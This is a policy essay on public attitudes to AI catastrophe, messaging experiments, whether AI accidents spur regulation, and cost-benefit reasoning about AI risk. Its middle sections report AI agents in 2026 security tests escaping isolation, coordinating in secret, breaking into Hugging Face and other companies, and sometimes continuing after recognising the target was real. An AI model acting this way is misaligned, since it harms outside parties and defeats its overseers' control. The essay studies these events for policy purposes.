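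Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, also found that extinction motivated people least. In March 2026 it ran a randomised experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. In its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group said it wanted to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its recent donors included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the craigslist Charitable Fund.

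A warning about extinction could rank below other messages in these comparisons and still persuade people. If a message about jobs persuaded ten people in a hundred to sign a petition and a message about extinction persuaded eight, the jobs message would rank higher, but the extinction message would be nearly as effective. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so they couldn't measure how much any message changed people's willingness to act. Johanna's experiment had a control group, and articles about catastrophe raised support for regulation.

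Two smaller studies also found that arguments about catastrophe can change minds. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, though there was no comparison group. Their views on whether humans might lose control did not clearly change. The loss of confidence in testing could help or hurt a campaign, because people who doubt the tests may want stricter limits or may see no point in a law that requires tests. In the main experiment, another 718 people read neutral descriptions of AI, and it made little difference whether the language was human-like. This suggests that a text's argument probably matters more than its wording.

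*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. The audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject before, and by 3 points among people who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than most people, so the result is weak evidence about people who would never attend.

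People who reject the argument often do so because other dangers seem more pressing. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked Americans about the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of those who disagreed, 36% mentioned other priorities, 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Some objected to the comparison with nuclear war, so a comparison meant to show that the danger is serious may make it less believable.

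The evidence favours messages about harms close to home for getting people's attention. But Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people in focus groups cared a lot about the risk to jobs and seldom connected it to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Arguments about catastrophe can persuade people who are already listening, and may be necessary to win support for a pause.

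### Would the support carry over?

Trippenbach and colleagues expect that concern about jobs and children would make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for measures against catastrophe too. None of these experiments tested that. To test it, researchers would have to raise people's concern about jobs, for example, and then measure whether they became more willing to accept the costs of preventing a catastrophe.

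Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides indirect evidence. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious held two rounds in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Proposals in the research included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch".

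A voter worried about scams or children's safety can support some of the same rules as a voter worried about extinction. The two are less likely to agree on a long halt to the most advanced systems, because people who fear only present harms have little reason to accept its drawbacks.

Concern about a narrow harm can help build support for a broader law. The death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had seen a great deal of online material about suicide and self-harm, helped build support for Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. The Act covers far more than the material she saw, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But protecting people who use online services, as the Act does, is a different task from controlling a dangerous system inside a company's laboratory.

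### Films, stories and demonstrations

If people neglect a danger because they have no memory of it, a vivid story might partly make up for the missing experience. The best-known attempt is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million people watched it on 20 November 1983. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in opinion on nuclear policy. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing research by Schofield and Pavelchak, nonetheless credit the film with making nuclear war more salient. Both findings could be right, because a film can make people think more about a danger without changing what they want done. Weeks of publicity may also have changed some minds before the first survey.

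President Ronald Reagan also saw the film before it was broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He signed a major nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union four years later, but that had many other causes.

Viewers of a film about AI would have fewer relevant images and memories to draw on. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Readers of written scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes in detail how AI might escape human control, have no such memories. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that readers dismiss the rapid progress in *AI 2027* as unrealistic, but did not test this.

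More personal stories have had measurable effects. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write about how an event might affect their own lives. It asks about their circumstances, describes how the event begins for them and suggests phrases as they write. In one experiment with 1,007 people, some spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist after cuts to medical training. In another with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The comparison groups read a prepared story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

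| Increase, in standard deviations | Medical training cuts | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close it felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10, could be chance | 0.67 |

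If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.54 means that about 70% of the writers supported satellite security more than the average reader of the prepared story did. The writing made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but it changed opinions about satellite security much more than opinions about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this difference because satellite security is less politically divisive. In the first experiment, the writing changed opinions mainly among people who knew little about the issue. Both findings are encouraging for unfamiliar hazards, though AI is already more divisive than satellite security.

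The usual advice to tell the story of one victim may not work for AI catastrophe. In one experiment, readers found stories about AI risk less vivid when they featured a single victim than when they featured a group.

Real incidents may be more convincing than stories. In Engagious' second round, the script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible. However, it gives no figures and names no sponsor. It had also changed other parts of the script. For example, the new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive.

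Researchers can also demonstrate dangerous behaviour by setting up a test in which a system deceives its operators. The dial tests suggest that people would find this alarming. But people might also dismiss it because the researchers arranged it, which is harder to do with an unplanned incident.

### Messengers and parties

In the first round, Engagious tried to make catastrophe believable by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so their warnings may do little to persuade people who are not already worried.

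Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did, but most of them still supported a binding international agreement.

A message may become much less persuasive once people associate it with a political party. In experiments by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, students judged welfare policies mostly by which party supposedly supported them. Liberal students backed a harsh policy when they thought Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed a generous one when they thought Republicans did. Most students did not think the party's position had influenced them. If voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, a better explanation of the danger may not persuade the other party's supporters.

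### How long the effects last

Johanna, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions soon after people read or heard the message. A week later, people may have forgotten it or heard a good argument against it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows that a large effect in a survey can be a poor guide to what a long campaign would achieve in daily life. People who had one open conversation about a universal basic income with a chatbot that argued against their view moved towards its side by 0.36 standard deviations. But when an AI system tried to persuade people covertly on the same topic over eight weeks, the estimated effect was only about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote, and the true effect could have been zero. The methods differed in more than duration, so the comparison does not show how quickly a change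 in opinion fades.

People can also change their minds without changing what they do. In the early 1970s, Leon Robertson and colleagues used a cable television system to show seat belt advertisements to some households in a town but not others for nine months. Observers then recorded which drivers were wearing belts, and the advertisements had made no measurable difference. In more recent experiments, persuasive chatbots increased the share of people who signed petitions by about 20 percentage points, but the chatbots' effects on people's opinions did not predict their effects on behaviour.

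Repeating a message might make its effect last longer, but it could also cause warning fatigue. An experiment that followed people for months and recorded whether they wrote to a legislator would be far more informative than another survey taken minutes after people read an article.

### Is it right to frighten people?

Price recounts that the editors of Nature condemned "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" in 2023. Frightening people can distress them and, as the extra road deaths after 11 September suggest, lead them to do something more dangerous. But if a danger is real, people may need to know about it to decide what their government should do, and withholding it because it is upsetting would take that decision away from them. The objection to frightening people is strongest when a message exaggerates the odds, hides disagreement among experts or gives people nothing they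 can do.

Messages about harms close to home can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be", and note that the death of one teenager can make people think such deaths are more common than they are. A campaigner who worries mainly about extinction but talks only about jobs also conceals a motive, even if every statement about jobs is true. Voters who discover this may trust later warnings less.

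Personalised stories raise the same problem, because they can make a risk feel close without showing how likely it is. An AI company could use such stories to have patients imagine that safety rules had delayed a cure for their own illness. Giving the estimated odds with the story, and saying who disputes them, would also let people judge the danger.

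## Would an AI accident bring about effective policy?

People who worry about AI catastrophe often assume that governments will act once an accident has frightened them. This was hard to check until 2026, because there had been no clear case of AI systems escaping a test and attacking strangers' computers. Between July and September of that year, three leading AI companies disclosed that their systems had done this. The accidents killed nobody, so they are evidence only on whether a mild warning is enough.

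### What happened in the summer of 2026

In early July OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and meant to keep them off the internet. Some agents got past the barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. The next day OpenAI (2026) published a first statement, calling the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

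OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found ways to exchange messages and divide up the work. They took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the break-in was probably unauthorised but continued with it, while others declined to take part. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. It also admitted that one of its teams had seen early signs in late May, and that the people who handled a related problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

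After OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. A set-up error had left the test computers online, although the instructions told the models they were offline. Each of the three incidents involved a different model. The oldest kept attacking after its written reasoning had identified the target as real, while the newest stopped.

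Google was the last to disclose. On 18 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that it did no damage. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

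By that time, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI firms had also signed a petition, in July, for a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for doing so, Fortune (2026) explained, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging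 for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports these statements and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reply: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Who acted, and how fast

The companies acted first. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, held back its largest planned training run and extended automatic monitoring to more of its internal work. According to the Center for AI Safety, it also delayed a new model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. Astra came out on 3 September, about six weeks after the first statement. OpenAI gives both the accident and Astra's abilities as reasons for the stricter safeguards, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change was due to the accident alone.

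The White House did much less in public. On 23 July an official said the president's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, while members of Congress proposed an emergency "kill switch" and compulsory audits (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). When asked about controls on AI companies the following week, President Trump replied, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here" (The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*).

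The administration was already preparing a policy. In June it had said it would ask companies to submit models with advanced hacking abilities for voluntary government tests before release. In early August it showed selected companies the final framework at a meeting where they could not photograph or scan it. The document had no process for reporting accidents to the public, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc".

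Rozen and Alper, two Reuters journalists, found that both Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters blamed the weak response on his ties to the technology industry. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who opposes most regulation, wanted at least a basic regulatory framework for AI. AI safety had not yet become one party's cause, and this shared complaint leaves room for a law that both parties could support.

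The European Commission could act under existing law. Its AI Office could enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models from 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's first statement. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies, and that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

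The incidents led to voluntary changes within weeks and official questions within three months. The Commission could compel answers because legislators had passed the AI Act before the incidents, much as Taiwan in 2020 used powers it had created after SARS. In Washington, where no comparable law existed, the incidents mostly led to proposals.

### Does AI policy need a warning shot?

The argument that effective AI policy will require an accident rests on the history of other hazards. The Dutch dikes, the American Oil Pollution Act and the treaties on nuclear accidents all followed disasters. Limits on AI would cost a powerful industry more than most of those measures cost anyone, and few voters consider AI a priority. On this view, politicians will not confront the industry until voters have seen AI do serious harm.

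Some people reply that an AI catastrophe should be compared to war rather than to disasters such as oil spills. An oil spill does not threaten senators' lives, so they can wait for one to happen before acting, but a catastrophe that could kill everyone would kill presidents and their families too. Leaders who understood this would prepare in advance, as they do for a possible war with a rival power. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one. People who make this argument also think that public concern is growing without a disaster, that job losses could create the political will for limits, and that the main obstacle is inattention, which campaigns and small incidents can fix.

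The argument is stronger on why leaders would act than on what they would do. Governments that understood the atomic bomb early raced to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the terms and built tens of thousands of warheads. Bessent's answer in September followed the same logic, that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Bessent took the technology very seriously and concluded that the United States should keep going. Fear for their own lives would give leaders a reason to slow down only if they believed that the AI system itself was the danger, whoever built it.

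Some campaigners reply that they expect accidents but think most will be wasted. They argue that an event persuades people if they already know that such evidence would mean danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see something to do about it. Without that preparation, the event usually confuses them.

Suppose an AI system that runs hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The first hospital blames a power cut and the next a faulty update. Lawyers offer explanations that suit their clients. By the time investigators find the common cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. The next case seems less shocking because they have heard of something like it before. These campaigners also object to hoping for a disaster, since the purpose of their work is to prevent one.

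Some evidence from 2026 fits this account. Most people in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the break-in at Hugging Face until a script explained it to them. But the account is hard to test, because anyone an accident does persuade can be said to have been ready for it. It also seems too strong as a general rule. People did not need to have studied reactor safety to respond to the Chernobyl explosion, because a cloud of fallout is easier to understand than a stolen password.

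### What an accident would have to do

Listing what a warning shot needs to lead to good policy makes the disagreement more precise. The table lists eight conditions and applies them to two often-discussed accidents, a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help and an AI-assisted cyberattack on essential services.

| Condition | Meaning | AI-aided pandemic | AI-aided cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
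| Likely | It could plausibly happen with foreseeable systems | Yes | Yes, smaller ones have |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | People feel the harm or can picture it | Yes | Yes, if services stop |
| Sudden | The harm arrives in one short period | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Yes | Doubtful |
| Attributed to AI | People accept that AI helped to cause it | Doubtful | Probably |
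| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Response available | A worked-out policy has advocates ready | Depends on earlier work | Depends on earlier work |

A pandemic would be terrible enough, but people might never connect it with AI. Scientists have still not settled where COVID-19 came from or where the 1918 influenza began. Showing that a chatbot had helped design a virus would be even harder. The culprit could have split the questions among several accounts or used a model on a private computer, and a company that found incriminating records might prefer to hide them. A severe pandemic could also take up all of governments' attention while AI companies kept working.

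Even with proof, the public might not direct its anger at AI development, because scientists would be using AI to design vaccines and the obvious remedy would be better preparation for pandemics. That would be worthwhile, but the experience after COVID-19 suggests that governments might not provide even that.

Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, since agents leave signs such as code changes made faster than a person could type. Whether people care about an attack depends mainly on how much it disrupts daily life. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. The attack did no physical damage, yet Americans noticed it far more than a 2015 attack that was more sophisticated and cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours.

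People expect cyberattacks, which makes them less likely to bring about effective policy. If they become slightly worse every month, people may never all realise at once that something has changed. Angry voters may also demand better defences, which companies would build with more AI.

An accident seems unlikely to meet all eight conditions on the list. If it had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the conditions were independent, it would meet all eight about 17% of the time. But the conditions are not independent, since an accident that shocks people will usually be sudden and unexpected, and an accident might change policy without meeting every condition. There may also be many accidents. With ten, the chance that at least one met all eight conditions would be about 84% on the same assumptions. Those assumptions are generous in one respect, because each accident makes the next less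 surprising.

### How the 2026 incidents measure up

The incidents exposed a loss of control before it did great harm. They also resembled the feared catastrophe more closely than a pandemic would. In OpenAI's case, agents had taken dangerous actions that no human directed, which is a small-scale version of the same problem.

The incidents had little of the emotional impact that draws public attention. No service stopped, nobody was hurt, and a stolen credential offers little to show on television. The two victims that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed anything.

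The news also came out gradually. Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires that officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time, but OpenAI published its full account five weeks after its first statement, and Google's incident stayed out of the news for four months. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, thought the public had not reacted more strongly because this slow release left people with little basis for an informed opinion. By September, Sabin's headline described Google as "the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap".

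The break-in at Hugging Face surprised some audiences more than others. It shocked the technology industry, according to Rozen and Alper, but researchers had predicted for years that a capable system might cheat on a test in ways its developers did not foresee. To people who had never heard that prediction, the break-in was just another story about hackers.

The companies had records of what their agents did and admitted responsibility, so it was unusually clear that AI was involved. It was still unclear whether to blame the model or the people who set up the test. There was a backlash in Congress and among some AI researchers, but it was hard to detect among the public, since the poll that used the same question in March and September found no change.

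Coxon's resignation may have attracted more attention than the incidents had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread so widely when so many similar ones had not. One possible reason is that the summer's news had made the warning easier to believe. Another is that Coxon had given up a job. But Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not said what people should do about it. Alarmed readers had no next step, like the Yale students who read about tetanus but were not given a map to the clinic.

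Together, the incidents met perhaps half of the conditions and produced a partial response. This is only one test, and other events complicate it. In the same weeks, OpenAI released a far more capable model, its researchers announced a historic proof in mathematics, and an election campaign was under way. Any of these could have made officials pay more attention to AI or distracted them from the accidents.

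### The sceptics' case

Some observers think the incidents were evidence of little more than careless testing. The companies had told their models to attack computers and had deliberately removed safeguards to see what the models could do. In Anthropic's tests, the models were also wrongly told that there was no internet connection. A model that then attacked whatever it could reach was doing roughly what it had been told. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and Google does not regard its own as misalignment at all. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, similarly thought the details pointed to human error.

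Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took over four and a half days. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that this number does not show that an AI went rogue, and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. The number sounds alarming, but it may only reflect how fast a program can act.

The argument that human error was to blame is persuasive for Google's incidents and most of Anthropic's. It is much weaker for OpenAI's, where the agents were supposed to be isolated but got past the barriers on their own. Some continued after noting that they were outside the scope of the task, and OpenAI described the conduct as misaligned despite having strong reason to call it a configuration error. Human error is also not a very reassuring explanation. People will keep making mistakes, and a harmless system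 would not break into three companies because someone forgot to disconnect it.

A more hopeful reading is that the safeguards worked. Hugging Face caught the intruders, and Anthropic's newest model stopped on its own. Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that better controls could overcome the problem, but warned that three incidents are too few to show a trend. OpenAI later found that its agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the test when they ran with the instructions and software its customers get.

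But those protections were missing from the tests in which the company's most capable model was running. Even if a hundredfold reduction lowered the failure rate from one run in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a company that carried out a million runs could still expect a hundred failures.

Safeguards and luck both helped prevent something worse. Hugging Face's defenders removed the agents from its systems. Inside OpenAI's network, however, the agents gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July, the same day a security alert finally led staff to investigate. The damage before then was limited mostly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. Agents with the same access and a more harmful aim could have done much more damage.

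AI companies' warnings can also be suspected of being publicity, because calling a product dangerously clever also advertises it, and the firms issuing warnings kept releasing stronger models. New York politician Alex Bores said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

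Bores's point is a good reason to judge companies by what they lobby for, but it does not show that anyone staged or inflated the incidents. Hugging Face found the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible, and Google confirmed its own incident only after a newspaper had the story. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation of the OpenAI agents' behaviour. They still depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence, and Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had not disclosed everything.

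### How an accident could make policy worse

An accident that frightens everyone can still lead to the wrong law. The most likely mistake after a cyberattack is to treat it only as a reason to build more AI. In its first statement, OpenAI urged other organisations to apply for access to its models so that they could defend themselves. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power to AI-based defences, according to Interactive Brokers (2026).

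That request was reasonable, because Hugging Face had used AI models of its own to contain the attack and reconstruct what happened, and attackers will have these tools whether or not defenders do. But money for defence gives companies another reason to develop stronger hacking abilities, and it does nothing about a system that its developers cannot control. Politicians who can answer the public's alarm by funding defence may also feel no need to restrain developers.

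Blame could also fall on a rival country. If a hostile state used AI agents to shut down part of the American power grid, it would probably do so during a wider conflict, and voters would be angry at the state rather than at the technology. Congress would be more likely to pay for American agents that could strike back than to slow AI development. Even without such an attack, officials responded to the events of 2026 by talking about China.

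Rules written in a hurry tend to fit the last event. In November, President Trump's AI task force discussed having critical industries report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Such reports would be useful, but they would not reveal a model that deceived its developers without attacking anybody, or one that helped a customer make a pathogen. OpenAI warned that future incidents may look different from this one.

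Rules written before an event can also miss it. The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a framework for testing models before release might not have covered it. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap because it exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that Commission officials may argue that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research, but that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also leaves open whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Legislators had mostly pictured a dangerous product reaching the public, but the first serious accident happened during research. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, an analysis for a Washington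 think tank, found deep flaws in both AI regulation and the companies' security.

Punishing the companies could also backfire. Anthropic found its incidents by voluntarily searching old records, and then told the victims. If only companies that look for incidents and disclose them are investigated, managers will learn to look less. Aviation regulators deal with the same problem by protecting pilots who promptly report their own honest mistakes, while still punishing recklessness. A similar policy for AI would make hiding an accident an offence and reduce the penalty for reporting one, although a company that expected leniency might take less care to prevent accidents.

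## How should AI policy be designed for such a public?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the law professor Cass Sunstein argues that a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. For AI, this would mean respecting most people's preference for safety over speed, while checking separately how dangerous a system is and whether a proposed law would help. A government that ignored the polls would impose burdens that voters had never accepted, but following them closely would lead it to tighten its AI rules after each alarming story and neglect them in between.

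### The precautionary principle

The strongest versions of the precautionary principle require anyone who creates a risk to prove that the activity is safe. Sunstein's main objection is that precautions create risks too, so the principle forbids every option. Suppose an AI model might help a terrorist design a virus and might also help doctors design a vaccine. Under the principle, the government can't allow the model, because nobody has proved it safe, and can't block it either, because nobody has proved that going without the vaccine is safe. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they consider only the dangers that come easily to mind.

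Sunstein also warns that frightened people largely ignore probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, a typical participant would have paid $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, a typical participant would have paid $1 and $18. If AI catastrophe frightens people in the same way, they may demand the same law whether the chance of it is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

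Wiener thinks people neglect rare catastrophes because they have no experience of them. He favours precaution, though he accepts that precautions carry risks too. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Wiener argue that regulators should count the dangers a measure would create as well as those it would remove, and look for measures that reduce several dangers at once. For the AI model above, that might mean letting vetted laboratories use its full biological abilities and blocking those abilities for everyone else.

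Sunstein does support extra precaution against the largest disasters. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses his example of three problems that would each kill 200 people on average. One is certain to kill 200, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would deal with the last problem first, because losing 200 million people would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Sunstein and Wiener therefore disagree less about extreme risks than their views of the precautionary principle suggest.

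Much of the public may not share that priority. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks with the same average death toll. In 13, people preferred the option with a chance of many deaths and a chance of few or none. Three found the opposite, and three were mixed. Wording also affects people's choices. In a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78% chose to gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, while 72% chose the certain outcome when they were described as lives saved. The studies used hypothetical choices, mostly about fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are a poor guide to what people would want in a real catastrophe. Even so, they give officials little reason to base priorities on surveys.

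### What a small cut in risk is worth

Cost-benefit analysis respects people's preferences in another way, by starting from what they pay to protect themselves. American agencies estimate this mainly from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life.

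The same method can value a policy that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, the calculation is:

340 million × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

That is about half of what the US government spends in a year, and it counts only American lives. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* makes a similar calculation with more cautious assumptions. The table applies those assumptions to this example one after another.

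| Assumption added | Value of the 0.1-point cut |
|---|---|
| None | $3.4 trillion |
| The catastrophe kills five people in nine | $1.9 trillion |
| The benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $960 billion |
| A life is worth $7 million | $670 billion |

Shulman and Thornley use a slightly smaller population and get $646 billion. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, or about $120 per American per year. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on the interests of future generations.

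They see a political advantage in cost-benefit analysis because it seldom requires people to pay much more than the protection is worth to them. Some philosophers argue that extinction would be overwhelmingly bad because it would prevent so many future lives. A government that acted on this view could justify cutting pensions and medical care to reduce the risk by a tiny amount, and voters would remove it from office.

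### The weakest inputs

The least certain number is the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley say a full defence of it would not fit in their chapter. They claim that, among possible worlds that match what we know about ours, their measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Using Ord's figures, they put the total risk from the three dangers at about 1.85% per decade, so the measures would need to remove about a twentieth of that risk to achieve a 0.1-point cut.

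A sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% per century, or about 0.01% per decade, cannot believe that a policy would cut it by 0.1 percentage points, because that is ten times the whole risk for the decade. The sceptic can still support some spending, but only a hundredth of the $3.4 trillion, since in the simple calculation a policy that removed a tenth of the sceptic's risk would be worth $34 billion.

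The value of a life is also doubtful at this scale. Estimates of it come from small risks, often about 1 in 10,000, and a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is ten times as large. The $3.4 trillion figure implies that every American would pay $10,000 for that cut, or $40,000 for a family of four, which many families don't have.

The argument also has less bearing on AI than its conclusion suggests. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of spending, of which nearly $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Their figures make a good case for research grants, but they don't show that slowing AI would be worthwhile, because most of the loss from a slowdown would be benefits that people had to go without.

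### The cost of delay and the case for resilience

Suppose AI will lead to treatments that prevent 100,000 American deaths a year. Delaying them by a year would mean 100,000 more deaths, a loss of $1 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. To justify that, the delay would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.03 percentage points. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of 10% per century might easily believe the delay would achieve this, but the sceptic could not. A delay in one country would also reduce the risk less if developers elsewhere carried on.

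Resilience means making society better able to withstand harm, whoever causes it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes strengthening defence from weakening offence, and notes that restricting dangerous abilities can also damage useful ones. For example, a model that cannot find software flaws cannot help repair them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

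Resilience has a political advantage too, because people can support it without agreeing about AI. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, even if no AI system ever helps anyone make a virus. Yet Congress would not pay for Biden's pandemic plan, so a strong case for resilience doesn't guarantee funding.

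Resilience measures, such as better masks and software patches, are a better choice than restricting development for misuse that society could survive and learn from. But they would do little against an AI system that could outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it. The case for restricting development is strongest where society might not recover from a single failure.

### Draft laws ready in advance

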